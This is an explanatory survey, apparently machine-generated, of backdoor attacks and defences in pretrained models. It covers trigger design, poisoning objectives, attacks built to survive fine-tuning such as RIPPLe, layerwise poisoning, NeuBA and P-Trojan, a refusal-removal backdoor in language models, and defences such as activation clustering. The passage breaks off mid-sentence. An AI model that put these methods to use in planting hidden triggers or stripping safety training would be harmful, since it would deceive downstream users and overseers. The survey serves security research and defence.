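# Backdoor attacks and defences in pretrained models: fine-tuning, few-shot adaptation, regression and text generation

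## What a backdoor is, and how pretrained models are adapted

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that stays dormant until an input contains a feature the attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects, so tests on ordinary data do not reveal the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a survey by Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), gives the example of a face-recognition system that could identify people correctly except that it admits any stranger in black-framed glasses as the administrator. The survey dates the surge of research to three papers from 2017. By 2019 the United States government had a programme, TrojAI, for detecting such tampering.

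The risk is greatest when people build on models they did not train. A pretrained model is one that an organisation has already trained on a large, general body of data. Others download it and adapt it to their own task, which costs far less than training a model from scratch, but they also inherit anything introduced by its makers, its data or its add-on parts.

A backdoor attacker tampers with a model so that one freely chosen signal works on any input, while taking care to leave accuracy intact. Two better-known attacks work differently. In an adversarial example attack, the attacker also fools the model with an altered input, but leaves the model unchanged and computes a perturbation, usually a new one for each input, that exploits weaknesses the model already has. Conventional data poisoning does interfere with training, but it aims to lower accuracy across the board, which a user who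 measures accuracy will notice.

### Trigger, target and poisoned sample

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker wants to make it label any review negative by adding the rare string "cf". The string is called the trigger, and the negative label is the target. To teach the model to link them, the attacker takes a positive training review, such as "A warm, funny film with a fine cast", inserts "cf" and changes the label to negative. The altered example is called a poisoned sample. If 100 of the 10,000 training reviews are altered this way, the poisoning rate is 1%.

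A model that has learned from this data still labels the original review positive, but it labels a review negative when "cf" is added, regardless of the rest of the text. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, use the same string and target as their standard example.

Besides words, triggers can be long passages of text, topics, cues in another language and even numerical vectors fed straight into the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list these in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and suggest thinking of a trigger as a kind of condition on the input. Poisoned samples can also have correct labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only examples that already belong to the target class (here, negative reviews), so a person who checks labels against texts finds nothing wrong.

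### The attacker's objective

The attacker wants two things from the same set of parameters, and the usual way to write this down is as a sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the desired ones:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x\in D_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(x\oplus\tau),\,y_t\big)$$

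Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $D_c$ is the set of clean examples, and $D_p$ is the set of examples to which the attacker adds the trigger $\tau$. The clean loss, on the left, compares the output for each untouched input $x$ with its correct answer $y$; keeping it low makes the model appear normal. The backdoor loss, on the right, compares the output for each triggered input with the target $y_t$. The attacker needs the clean loss because without it the model would label every input negative, and no one would use it.

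The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor counts in training relative to the ordinary task. An attacker who runs the training can choose $\lambda$ freely, but if the attacker only contributes data, the poisoning rate determines it. Ordinary training averages the loss equally over all examples, and that average is proportional to the formula above with $\lambda$ equal to the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. For the film reviews, $\lambda$ is 100 / 9,900, or about 0.01.

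A weight this small can be enough because the two losses rarely conflict. "cf" almost never appears in real reviews, so the model can keep both losses low. Li, Liu and colleagues reran an attack whose trigger was a topic, using three language models of one to four billion parameters. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack worked on 64–72% of triggered inputs.

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) adds another weighted term to the formula, which penalises poisoned samples that a person or a program could spot. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) gives the formula for large language models, with a "loss for normal task" and a "loss for backdoor task". It also describes implanting a backdoor by rewarding the bad behaviour during training on human feedback, or by editing the parameters directly.

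### How users adapt a pretrained model

The formula describes one round of training. A pretrained model usually goes through at least one more, run by a user who doesn't know about the backdoor. The form of this later adaptation determines how much it can disrupt the backdoor.

In full fine-tuning, the user continues training the model on examples of the new task, and every parameter can change. A common variant for images keeps the lower layers, which extract general features, and replaces only the layers that make the final decision.

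Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of new ones. Adapters, in the narrow sense, are small layers placed between the existing layers. LoRA leaves a chosen weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

$$W' = W + AB,$$

where $A$ has size $d \times r$, $B$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the user trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4%. Prompt tuning goes further and trains only a few vectors that precede the input, as if they were extra words. In everyday use "adapter" also means any small file of such trained parameters, LoRA matrices included.

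Prompt-based few-shot learning turns the task into filling in a blank. The review becomes "A warm, funny film with a fine cast. It was ___", and the user decides that "great" stands for positive and "terrible" for negative. The model learned to predict missing words during pretraining, so a handful of labelled reviews can be enough.

In support-set few-shot learning, the user supplies a few labelled examples of each class, called the support set. The model turns these examples and each new input into vectors, then assigns the input to the class whose examples are nearest. In-context learning puts the worked examples in the prompt, before the review to be classified, and a large language model continues the pattern.

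| Form of adaptation | Weights that move | Labelled data the user typically has |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All of them | Thousands of examples or more |
| PEFT: adapters | Small new layers | Hundreds to many thousands |
| PEFT: LoRA | Two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix | Hundreds to many thousands |
| PEFT: prompt tuning | A few vectors before the input | Hundreds to many thousands |
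| Prompt-based few-shot | All, or only the prompt's own parameters | A handful to a few dozen per class |
| Support-set few-shot | Usually none; some methods adjust a few layers | Often one to five per class |
| In-context learning | None | As many examples as fit in the prompt |

Parameters that stay fixed keep whatever the model's maker put into them. The amount of data also matters for defence, because a user with sixteen labelled reviews has little to retrain on or test with. In-context learning allows a backdoor that changes no weights. *Critical-CoT* (2026), a paper on attacks against step-by-step reasoning, describes an attacker who can alter the prompt and places poisoned examples among the worked ones. The model then follows the bad pattern whenever the trigger appears in a question.

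### Three attackers

An attacker who releases a pretrained model has the most power. They can change every parameter, choose the training data, set $\lambda$ and add further terms to the loss, but they cannot control what happens after the user downloads the model. Planting a backdoor this way is called weight poisoning. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the common case in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and the user's intended task, but not the user's data or fine-tuning method, and so has to use substitute data. If the attacker does not know the task either, the backdoor has to be task-agnostic, meaning that it must work whatever task the model is later adapted to.

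The victim of such a release sees a model that scores well on the usual tests. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that people who download models from public repositories can query them but typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the weights with the originals.

An attacker who supplies training data controls much less. In the account by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the attacker can alter the dataset but not the model, the training procedure or the system that later feeds inputs to the model. The victim controls all of these and can read every example. The size of the dataset protects the attacker, since nobody reads 10,000 reviews to find 100 odd ones, let alone a crawl of the web. Web data may also be only lightly filtered. Gao and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early large language model, on pages that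 at least three Reddit users had interacted with. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning and human feedback among the stages where language models can be poisoned.

The third attacker publishes an adapter, a small file that gives a well-known model a new skill or style. The attacker can change only the parameters in that file. The base model may be genuine, which makes the package look trustworthy. The victim sees only matrices of uninterpretable numbers and a description of their purpose. Once the victim merges a LoRA file into the model, the adapter's weights are no longer separate from the base model's, because only the sum $W + AB$ remains.

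These roles can overlap, and a defender seldom knows which one applies. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), a backdoor can reach a running service through third-party fine-tuning, a malicious adapter, a community checkpoint or a routine model update. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) assumes that the attacker has no fixed preference for a fine-tuning method, adapter size or architecture, which seems prudent.

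### When an attack on a label succeeds

For a classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model predicts the target label, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A successful attack has a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of an untampered model.

The ASR depends heavily on which test inputs are counted. If half of the test reviews are negative, an accurate classifier with no backdoor will label about half of the reviews negative with or without "cf", so its ASR over the whole set would be near 50%. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe a label flip rate, which counts only triggered inputs whose true label is not the target. For the film reviews, that means adding "cf" to positive reviews and counting how many the classifier then labels negative.

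### When the output is a number

Suppose a regression model (one that predicts numbers) rates reviews from 1 to 5 stars, and the attacker's target is 1.0. A review deserves 4.5, but the model gives it 1.2 when it contains the trigger "cf". Because the output is a number, there is no class label to match, and any cut-off for "close enough" would be arbitrary. Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore measure distances in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*. Attack error (AE) is the mean distance between the outputs on triggered inputs and the target. It is 0.2 for this review, and a low value means the attack works. Defended attack error (DAE), which Du and colleagues call "defending attack error", is the mean distance between the same outputs and the correct values. It is 3.3 for this review, and a defence should lower it.

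Their experiments on gaze estimation, in which a model predicts where a person is looking, show why both figures are needed to judge a defence. With one attack, the untreated model had an AE of 1.31 and a DAE of 15.90. A pruning method designed for classifiers raised AE to 6.68 but also raised DAE to 16.82, so the outputs moved away from the attacker's target without getting closer to the correct answer. DRMGuard, the defence that Du and colleagues propose, raised AE to 15.36 and cut DAE to 3.29.

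### When the output is text

An attacker might want a model that summarises a film's reviews to write a disparaging summary. Many different texts would meet this goal, so researchers need a way to decide whether the attack succeeded. They have checked for an exact match with a fixed sentence, searched for a keyword, or used another language model to judge the output.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained "teacher" models to answer any triggered request with one fixed refusal sentence, then trained "student" models on the teachers' outputs to test whether the backdoor transferred. Exact matching gave an ASR of 0.0% for every student. A judge model that checked the same kind of answers for any explicit refusal found refusals on up to 85.5% of triggered prompts, because the students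 had learned to refuse but used different words. The judge agreed with human labels in 98% of 50 sampled cases. This is a small check, but the judge's rate was also within one percentage point of exact matching on the teachers, which did repeat the sentence.

By the definition of a target used here, an attack must also shift the output in the direction the attacker intended. Li, Liu and colleagues reran a topic-triggered attack meant to make models write negatively about Joe Biden. None of the triggered answers were negative and about 70% were positive, compared with at most 0.5% for comparable topics. The trigger clearly had an effect, but the attack failed because the effect was the opposite of the intended one. It would have counted as a success under a measure that included any shift in sentiment. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause was either the poisoned texts, which a different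 model had written than in the original experiment, or a difference between the two judges.

A third difficulty is that an ASR for generated text means little without the rate on untriggered inputs. One example is the refusal-removal backdoor, which makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears. Its effect can differ between a base model, which has only been pretrained, and an instruct model, which has also been trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Li, Liu and colleagues planted this backdoor in a small base model, which then complied with 84% of harmful requests with the trigger and 78% without it. In a three-billion-parameter instruct model, the figures were 82% and 0%. The two ASRs are almost the same, but the trigger made a large difference only in the instruct model.

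Clean accuracy has no single equivalent for generated text either. Cheng and colleagues list the metrics used instead, including BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, which both measure overlap with a reference text.

### Measuring a detector

Many defences score how suspicious each input or model looks, without changing the model, and flag those that score above a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned inputs or backdoored models that are flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean ones that are flagged. Some papers report the false acceptance rate, which is the share of poisoned inputs that pass as normal (1 − TPR), and call the FPR the false rejection rate.

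AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. TPR at 5% FPR is the share of bad cases the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of good cases.

A detector can have a high AUROC but a TPR of zero at 5% FPR. For example, a detector might score 1,000 clean reviews and 100 reviews containing "cf" by how odd the text looks. If 100 of the clean reviews are full of misspellings, they might score highest, followed by the 100 triggered reviews and then the other 900 clean ones. Every triggered review outranks 900 of the 1,000 clean ones, so the AUROC is 90%. But a 5% FPR allows only 50 false alarms, and the 50 highest-scoring reviews are all misspelt clean ones, so the detector catches no triggered reviews within that limit.

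The same thing happens in practice, and researchers have argued about it for years in membership inference, the problem of telling whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) reports that one method catches 0% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, and recommends stating the TPR at a fixed low FPR. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two methods with nearly equal AUROC, about 81%, and finds that one catches far more members than the other at very low FPR. The case for reporting TPR at a low FPR is at least as strong for backdoors, since triggered inputs are presumably rare. Even at an FPR of 5%, which is a lenient limit, a service that handles a million clean queries a day would raise 50,000 false alarms daily.

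### Families of defence

What a defender can do depends on what the defender holds. Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter, and someone who reaches a model only through a paid interface cannot repair its weights. Within those limits, defences fall into five families:

- Filtering training data removes suspected poisoned samples before the model learns from them.
- Filtering inputs examines each query as it arrives, and blocks it or strips out the suspected trigger.
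- Trigger inversion searches by optimisation for an input change that would activate a hidden backdoor, and treats a suspiciously small one as evidence of tampering.
- Repairing weights retrains, prunes or edits the model so that the trigger loses its effect.
- Checking outputs during generation watches the text as the model produces it, as *SpecGuard* does by logging how often the main model accepts words that a small, clean helper model proposes.

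## Backdoors that survive fine-tuning, 2017 to 2026

By 2019, one experiment had given some evidence that a backdoor can survive when a user retrains a tampered model on clean data. The user might still reasonably expect it to disappear. Retraining usually replaces the final layer, so the attacker's chosen label may no longer exist. It also adjusts the other weights for a goal unrelated to the trigger, and neural networks tend to lose skills they are no longer trained on, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) wrote that transfer learning would completely disrupt any malicious rule in the original model, leaving the attacker only a short window between the customer's retraining and deployment.

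### Traffic signs and frozen layers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a detector for American traffic signs. One of their triggers was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. In one version, they labelled the poisoned samples as speed-limit signs, and the detector then classified 90.3% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limits. In another, they gave the poisoned samples random wrong labels, and accuracy on signs with a trigger fell to 1.3%.

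They then simulated a victim adapting the network to recognise Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the three layers that make the decision on clean Swedish images. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. For a Swedish network built from an American one without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points instead of 2.5. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, but it no longer steered the network to a chosen label, so this test has no ASR.

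Gu and colleagues traced the backdoor's survival to groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present and that retraining had not changed. When the attacker multiplied the weights feeding these neurons by 20 before release, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract is for this amplified version.

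The latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues exploits frozen layers deliberately, and it restores the target. Suppose a face-recognition model knows only celebrities, and the attacker's target is a politician whom some future user will add. No label exists yet, so the attacker ties the trigger to the features that the politician's face produces at an intermediate layer $K$:

$$\ell\big(y,\,F_\theta(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda\, D\big(F^{K}_\theta(x\oplus\tau),\;\phi\big)$$

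The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, $F^{K}_\theta$ is the output of layer $K$, $\phi$ is the typical output of that layer for clean pictures of the target, and $D$ is the mean squared difference between them. When the user later adds the politician as a class and trains on clean data, the new final layers learn to classify features like $\phi$ as this person, which completes the backdoor.

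After transfer, the ASR was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. The attacker needed at most 50 images of the target, and even a single image gave average ASRs between 46.6% and 92.4%. Clean accuracy fell little, if at all, in three of the tasks, but in face recognition it fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, which a careful user might notice.

The attack works only if the user includes the target among the new classes and leaves the first $K$ layers frozen. When the attacker used layer 14 of a 16-layer face model, the ASR dropped to 0% if the user retrained any earlier layer. The second condition was plausible in 2019 because tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last layer. An attacker can also put the same advice in the model's documentation.

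### Keeping the gradients from conflicting

Users of language models usually fine-tune every weight, so an attacker cannot rely on frozen layers to preserve a backdoor. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) asked whether a backdoor could also survive full fine-tuning. Their attacker has either the victim's dataset or a public substitute from another domain, and uses rare strings such as "cf" as triggers.

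What the attacker wants is a low backdoor loss after fine-tuning, and optimising for that directly would require simulating the whole of the victim's training for every candidate set of weights. Kurita and colleagues look at a single step instead. Let $L_P$ be the backdoor loss, $L_{FT}$ the victim's fine-tuning loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One step of clean fine-tuning changes the backdoor loss by approximately

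$$L_P\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big)-L_P(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_{FT}(\theta).$$

The sign of the inner product decides what happens. Suppose a model has two weights, the fine-tuning gradient is (1, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (−0.5, 1). The inner product is −0.5, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the backdoor loss by about 0.05. At weights where the backdoor gradient is (0, 1), the inner product is zero and the same step leaves the backdoor loss roughly where it was. The attack, named RIPPLe, searches for weights of this second kind by penalising negative inner products:

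$$L_P(\theta)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;-\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

The penalty preserves the backdoor because the victim's training no longer works against it, at least at first. But the penalty constrains only the starting point, while real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and it ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. Its success is therefore more an experimental finding than a consequence of the algebra.

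A second technique relies on the trigger being rare. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and fine-tuning hardly changes the embeddings of strings absent from the training data. Before applying RIPPLe, the attacker replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that already suggest the target, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive sentiment. The combined attack is called RIPPLES.

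Kurita and colleagues measure success by the label flip rate, the share of inputs from outside the target class that the attack moves into it. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, RIPPLe reached 99.8–100% after fine-tuning with common settings, whether the attacker had the victim's data or reviews from IMDb, Yelp or Amazon. Clean accuracy was 92.2–93.1%, against 92.9% for an untampered model. Ordinary training on poisoned samples, without RIPPLe's penalty, also reached 100% in every case except IMDb (14.5%). Contrary to the early expectation, then, fine-tuning failed to remove even a backdoor planted by a crude attack. The penalty mainly improved clean accuracy and reduced the attacker's dependence on the victim's data.

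Results were similar for toxicity detection, where RIPPLES had flip rates of 96.7–100%. Spam detection was harder to attack, even though Kurita and colleagues inserted 30 trigger words into each message. They suspect that the signs of spam, such as repeated talk of get-rich-quick schemes, are too strong and clear to override easily. With access to the victim's dataset, RIPPLES flipped 57.8% of spam messages. Using the names of five technology companies as triggers, instead of nonsense strings, gave a flip rate of 100% on SST-2.

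### Hiding the backdoor in the early layers

RIPPLES's flip rate fell to between 50% and 63% when the victim fine-tuned on SST-2 with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) attribute the drop to the backdoor's location in the model. Earlier attacks compute the backdoor loss from the last layer's output, so training changes the upper layers most. The victim's fine-tuning also changes these layers most, because they adapt to the task at hand, while the early layers hold general knowledge of language that serves almost any task.

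Their remedy is to compute the loss at every layer. If $h_i$ and $\hat h_i$ are the vectors that summarise a clean text and its triggered version at layer $i$, and $g$ is one simple classifier shared by all layers, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(g(\hat h_i),\,y_t\big)+\ell\big(g(h_i),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Even the first layers then have to react to the trigger, and fine-tuning changes them little. Li, Song and colleagues support this account with two measurements. They took a prediction from each layer of a fine-tuned model and found that the backdoor had faded only in the top few layers. They also compared the summary vectors of triggered and clean texts, which differed only in the upper layers with RIPPLe but from the first layers on with layerwise poisoning.

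The table compares the two papers' label flip rates, in percent, on SST-2 when the attacker has the victim's dataset. Kurita and colleagues measured the rates in the first two columns, and Li, Song and colleagues measured those in the third.

| Attack | Learning rate 0.00002, batches of 32 | 0.00005, batches of 8 | 0.0001, batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untampered model) | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
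| Ordinary training on poisoned samples | 100 | 39.5 | 12.0 |
| RIPPLe | 100 | 50.5 | 18.0 |
| RIPPLES | 100 | 63.1 | not tested |
| Layerwise poisoning | not reported | not tested | 56.5 |

The untampered model provides a baseline for the last column, since even a clean classifier mislabels some sentences. At 12.0%, ordinary poisoning has almost no effect left, while the layerwise backdoor still works on more than half of the inputs. Its clean accuracy is three points lower (89.5% against 92.5%). The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, because Li, Song and colleagues left out the embedding replacement that made RIPPLES more durable.

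The layerwise backdoor was much weaker on long texts. IMDb reviews average about 230 words, compared with ten in SST-2. When the attacker had poisoned the model with SST-2 data, inserting one trigger into each IMDb review flipped 15.0% of labels, and inserting ten flipped 55.7%.

The same paper describes a way to evade a defence that Kurita and colleagues had proposed. That defence inserts every word of the vocabulary into sample texts and looks for rare words that flip many labels. Layerwise poisoning can use a pair such as "cf bb" as its trigger and train the model to ignore either string alone. The defender would then have to try combinations of words, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the trigger. The pair flipped 54.5% of labels on SST-2.

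### Tying the trigger to a vector

The attacks described so far all require some knowledge of the victim's task. Two papers from 2021 describe attacks on language models that work without it. The attacker trains the pretrained model to produce a fixed internal representation for any text that contains the trigger. A classifier built on a pretrained model typically takes as input a single vector that summarises the text, so if that vector is the same for every text with the trigger, the classifier must give all those texts the same label.

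*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called NeuBA, which adds a backdoor loss to the ordinary pretraining loss. The added loss pulls the summary vector of any triggered input towards a vector fixed in advance. The training data are general books or images, unrelated to any later task. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) also uses a fixed vector, called a predefined output representation (POR). Its attack trains the backdoored model to match a frozen copy of the clean model on every output except the summary vector of triggered text.

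The attacker can force all triggered texts to share a label but cannot choose which one. In the film review example, suppose the model turns each text into two numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Clean positive reviews come out at (1, 0), clean negative ones at (−1, 0), and any text containing "cf" at (0, 3). The user adds a classifier that computes $a u_1 + b u_2$ and answers "positive" if the result is above zero.

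Training on clean reviews makes $a$ positive but leaves $b$ at its random starting value, because the second number is zero in all of them. If $b$ starts at 0.2, every triggered review scores 0.6 and is labelled positive, but if it starts at −0.2, every triggered review scores −0.6 and is labelled negative. Either way, the classifier labels every clean review correctly. The user draws the random value after the download, so the attacker can't know it in advance.

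Zhang and colleagues found that the label a trigger produced changed with the random seed of the fine-tuning run. An attacker can get round this by planting several triggers with widely separated vectors, then querying the finished service to learn which label each one produces. In the example, a second trigger tied to (0, −3) would always give the opposite label to the first. NeuBA uses six triggers. If each independently had an even chance of producing either label, all six would miss the wanted label in one run out of 64 on average.

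After fine-tuning on three two-class text tasks, NeuBA's attack success rate was between 91.9% and 100% for the language models BERT and RoBERTa. It was 100% for two image models on three two-class tasks. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of that of untampered models. The success rates are somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues ran five seeds and took the best result for each label, although most triggers came close to 100% in most runs. Tasks with more classes than triggers remain difficult for the method.

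Shen and colleagues reject the attack success rate (ASR) as a measure for text. They instead measure how many times the trigger must appear before the classifier errs, and what share of the text those triggers take up. By these measures, the attack worked on 12 classification datasets and six types of language model. It also extends to tasks that label every word, such as finding names in a text, if the attacker fixes the vectors of all the words concerned. To test the supply chain, they uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of such models, which confirmed the threat.

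*BadEncoder* (2021) plants a backdoor in an image encoder, a model that turns pictures into vectors for separate classifiers to use. Classifiers built on the same encoder for different tasks all inherited the backdoor, with high attack success rates and intact accuracy on clean images. The attack also worked on Google's ImageNet-trained encoder and on OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. People often build on such encoders with few or no labelled images, so there is little clean training to disturb the backdoor.

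### Successive rounds and unrelated tasks

Most of these experiments fine-tune the model once, but users may update a language model repeatedly and for different purposes. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested repeated fine-tuning in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, using models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor makes the model answer a sentiment question with a fixed refusal. The simulated user first fine-tunes on clean SST-2 data, as someone trying to remove a backdoor might, and then on programming and mathematics problems.

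Like RIPPLe, P-Trojan addresses the conflict between the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor. RIPPLe adjusts the weights so that the two gradients do not oppose each other, whereas P-Trojan searches for a trigger that makes them point in similar directions, so that fine-tuning on the clean task also trains the backdoor. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures their alignment, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For an arbitrary rare trigger, the cosine was 0.20, and the ASR fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on SST-2. For the optimised trigger, it was 0.60, and the ASR stayed at 100%.

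The next table gives the ASR in percent at release, after the SST-2 round, and after the programming and mathematics round. BadEdit is an attack that edits the weights directly.

| Attack | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary rare trigger | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| Trigger optimised for the backdoor loss only | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
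| BadEdit | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

The arbitrary trigger is a weak baseline, particularly in the Qwen model, which had learned it only half the time to begin with. The trigger in the second row is a better comparison because it was just as effective at release. It still faded, so the alignment of the gradients seems to account for the persistence. BadEdit hardly faded at all but never worked on much more than half of the inputs.

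The perfect scores after the last round depend on clean SST-2 examples, which Cui and colleagues mixed into that round. Mixing in such examples is a common way to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks, and without them the ASR in the Qwen model fell to 67%. The results only partly support the claim that the attack leaves normal performance intact. After both rounds, the backdoored Qwen model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, against 59% for an untampered model with the same training, although the backdoored model solved 58% when the rounds ran in the reverse order.

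A backdoor that survives fine-tuning can also work against the attacker. *Backdoor Complications* (2026) examines what happens when a user adapts a model to a different task from the one its backdoor was meant for. Across three pretrained language models and 15 datasets, the trigger made the outputs on unrelated tasks collapse into arbitrary classes. The example with two numbers suggests that this happens because the trigger still moves inputs into an unusual region, which the new classifier will assign to some class.

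Such behaviour can reveal the backdoor, though presumably only if someone enters a trigger, which is unlikely with "cf" but much more likely with a company's name. The same work also proposes an attack that avoids this problem by using extra datasets during poisoning to teach the model to behave normally on tasks other than the target. This suppressed the side effects on unseen tasks while keeping a nearly perfect ASR.

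### When clean fine-tuning does weaken a backdoor

The learning rate has the best evidence of affecting whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues tested RIPPLES on SST-2, changing one setting at a time. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the flip rate from 100% to 65.0%, while smaller batches alone left it at 99.7% and a different optimiser made no difference. This fits the algebra of the penalty, since the terms the penalty leaves out grow more than sixfold with that increase. Kurita and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down can be an effective countermeasure.

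Users can follow this advice only to a limited extent, however. With the higher learning rate and smaller batches, even an untampered model lost two points of accuracy on SST-2. In spam detection, training broke down at learning rates above 0.00002. The higher rate and smaller batches also help less in some tasks. In toxicity detection, RIPPLES still flipped 81.7–100% of labels with the same settings.

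More clean data helps mainly by letting the user retrain more of the model. In the face-recognition experiment of Yao and colleagues, retraining early layers removed the latent backdoor completely, but accuracy fell as the user unfroze more layers, because the same limited set of photographs had to determine more weights. Users choose transfer learning because they have little data, so few of them can use this defence without losing accuracy. A large dataset is also not enough by itself. NeuBA survived fine-tuning on 67,349 sentences from SST-2 about as well as on 3,807 pictures of traffic signs. These tests used different models and tasks, and none of the experiments varied only the amount of clean data, so the effect of quantity alone remains unmeasured.

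The difference between the attacker's task and the user's matters most when fine-tuning is aggressive. At the usual learning rate, RIPPLe was just as effective on SST-2 when the attacker had only reviews from another site. At a higher learning rate with smaller batches, it flipped 50.5% of labels when the attacker had the victim's own dataset, but only 10.3–29.6% otherwise. RIPPLES, which also replaces the trigger's embedding, closed most of that gap, flipping 63.1% with the victim's dataset and 50.0–55.8% without it.

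In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor weakened as the model got worse at the task it was attached to. When the last round contained only programming and mathematics, the Qwen model's accuracy on SST-2 fell to 81% and its ASR fell to 67%. Replaying clean SST-2 examples brought accuracy back to 88% and the ASR to 100%. Freezing part of the model kept accuracy at 95% and the ASR at 100%. A user who tries to preserve the model's old skills is therefore likely to preserve the backdoor as well.

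## Defences built for classifiers, 2018 to 2026

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves backdoors in place, so a user who suspects one needs a method that targets it directly. Researchers published the first such methods in 2018 and 2019, mostly for image classifiers. Each method looks for a trace that a backdoor leaves in a classifier, so it relies on some property of the task or attack that other settings may lack.

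### Filtering the training data

A poisoned film review and a genuine negative review get the same label for different reasons. The genuine one contains complaints, while the poisoned one contains praise and the string "cf". Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference inside the model:

1. Train a classifier on the whole untrusted dataset.
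2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the model computes the label.
3. Sort the examples by label and compress each set of activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

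The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when the data are clean. The most reliable test retrains the model without the suspect cluster, then labels that cluster with the new model. Genuine examples mostly keep their old label, while poisoned ones get the label of the class they came from. A second test, which needs no retraining, compares the sizes of the two clusters. Clean classes split roughly evenly (70 to 30 at worst), while poisoned classes split according to the share of poison. A third test scores how well two clusters fit the data, but some poisoned classes scored no higher than clean ones.

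In the film-review experiment, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative, so that they made up about 10% of the negative class. Clustering the model's activations separated these reviews perfectly from the genuine negative ones, giving clusters of 479 and 4,798 reviews. The most prominent words in the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the signature. This result depends on the trained model. On handwritten digits, clustering the activations was 99.97% accurate, compared with only 58.6% for clustering the raw images.

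Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the clusters with a single direction. For each label, they take the model's internal vector $R(x_i)$ for every example, subtract the mean $\bar R$, and find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. Each example then gets the outlier score

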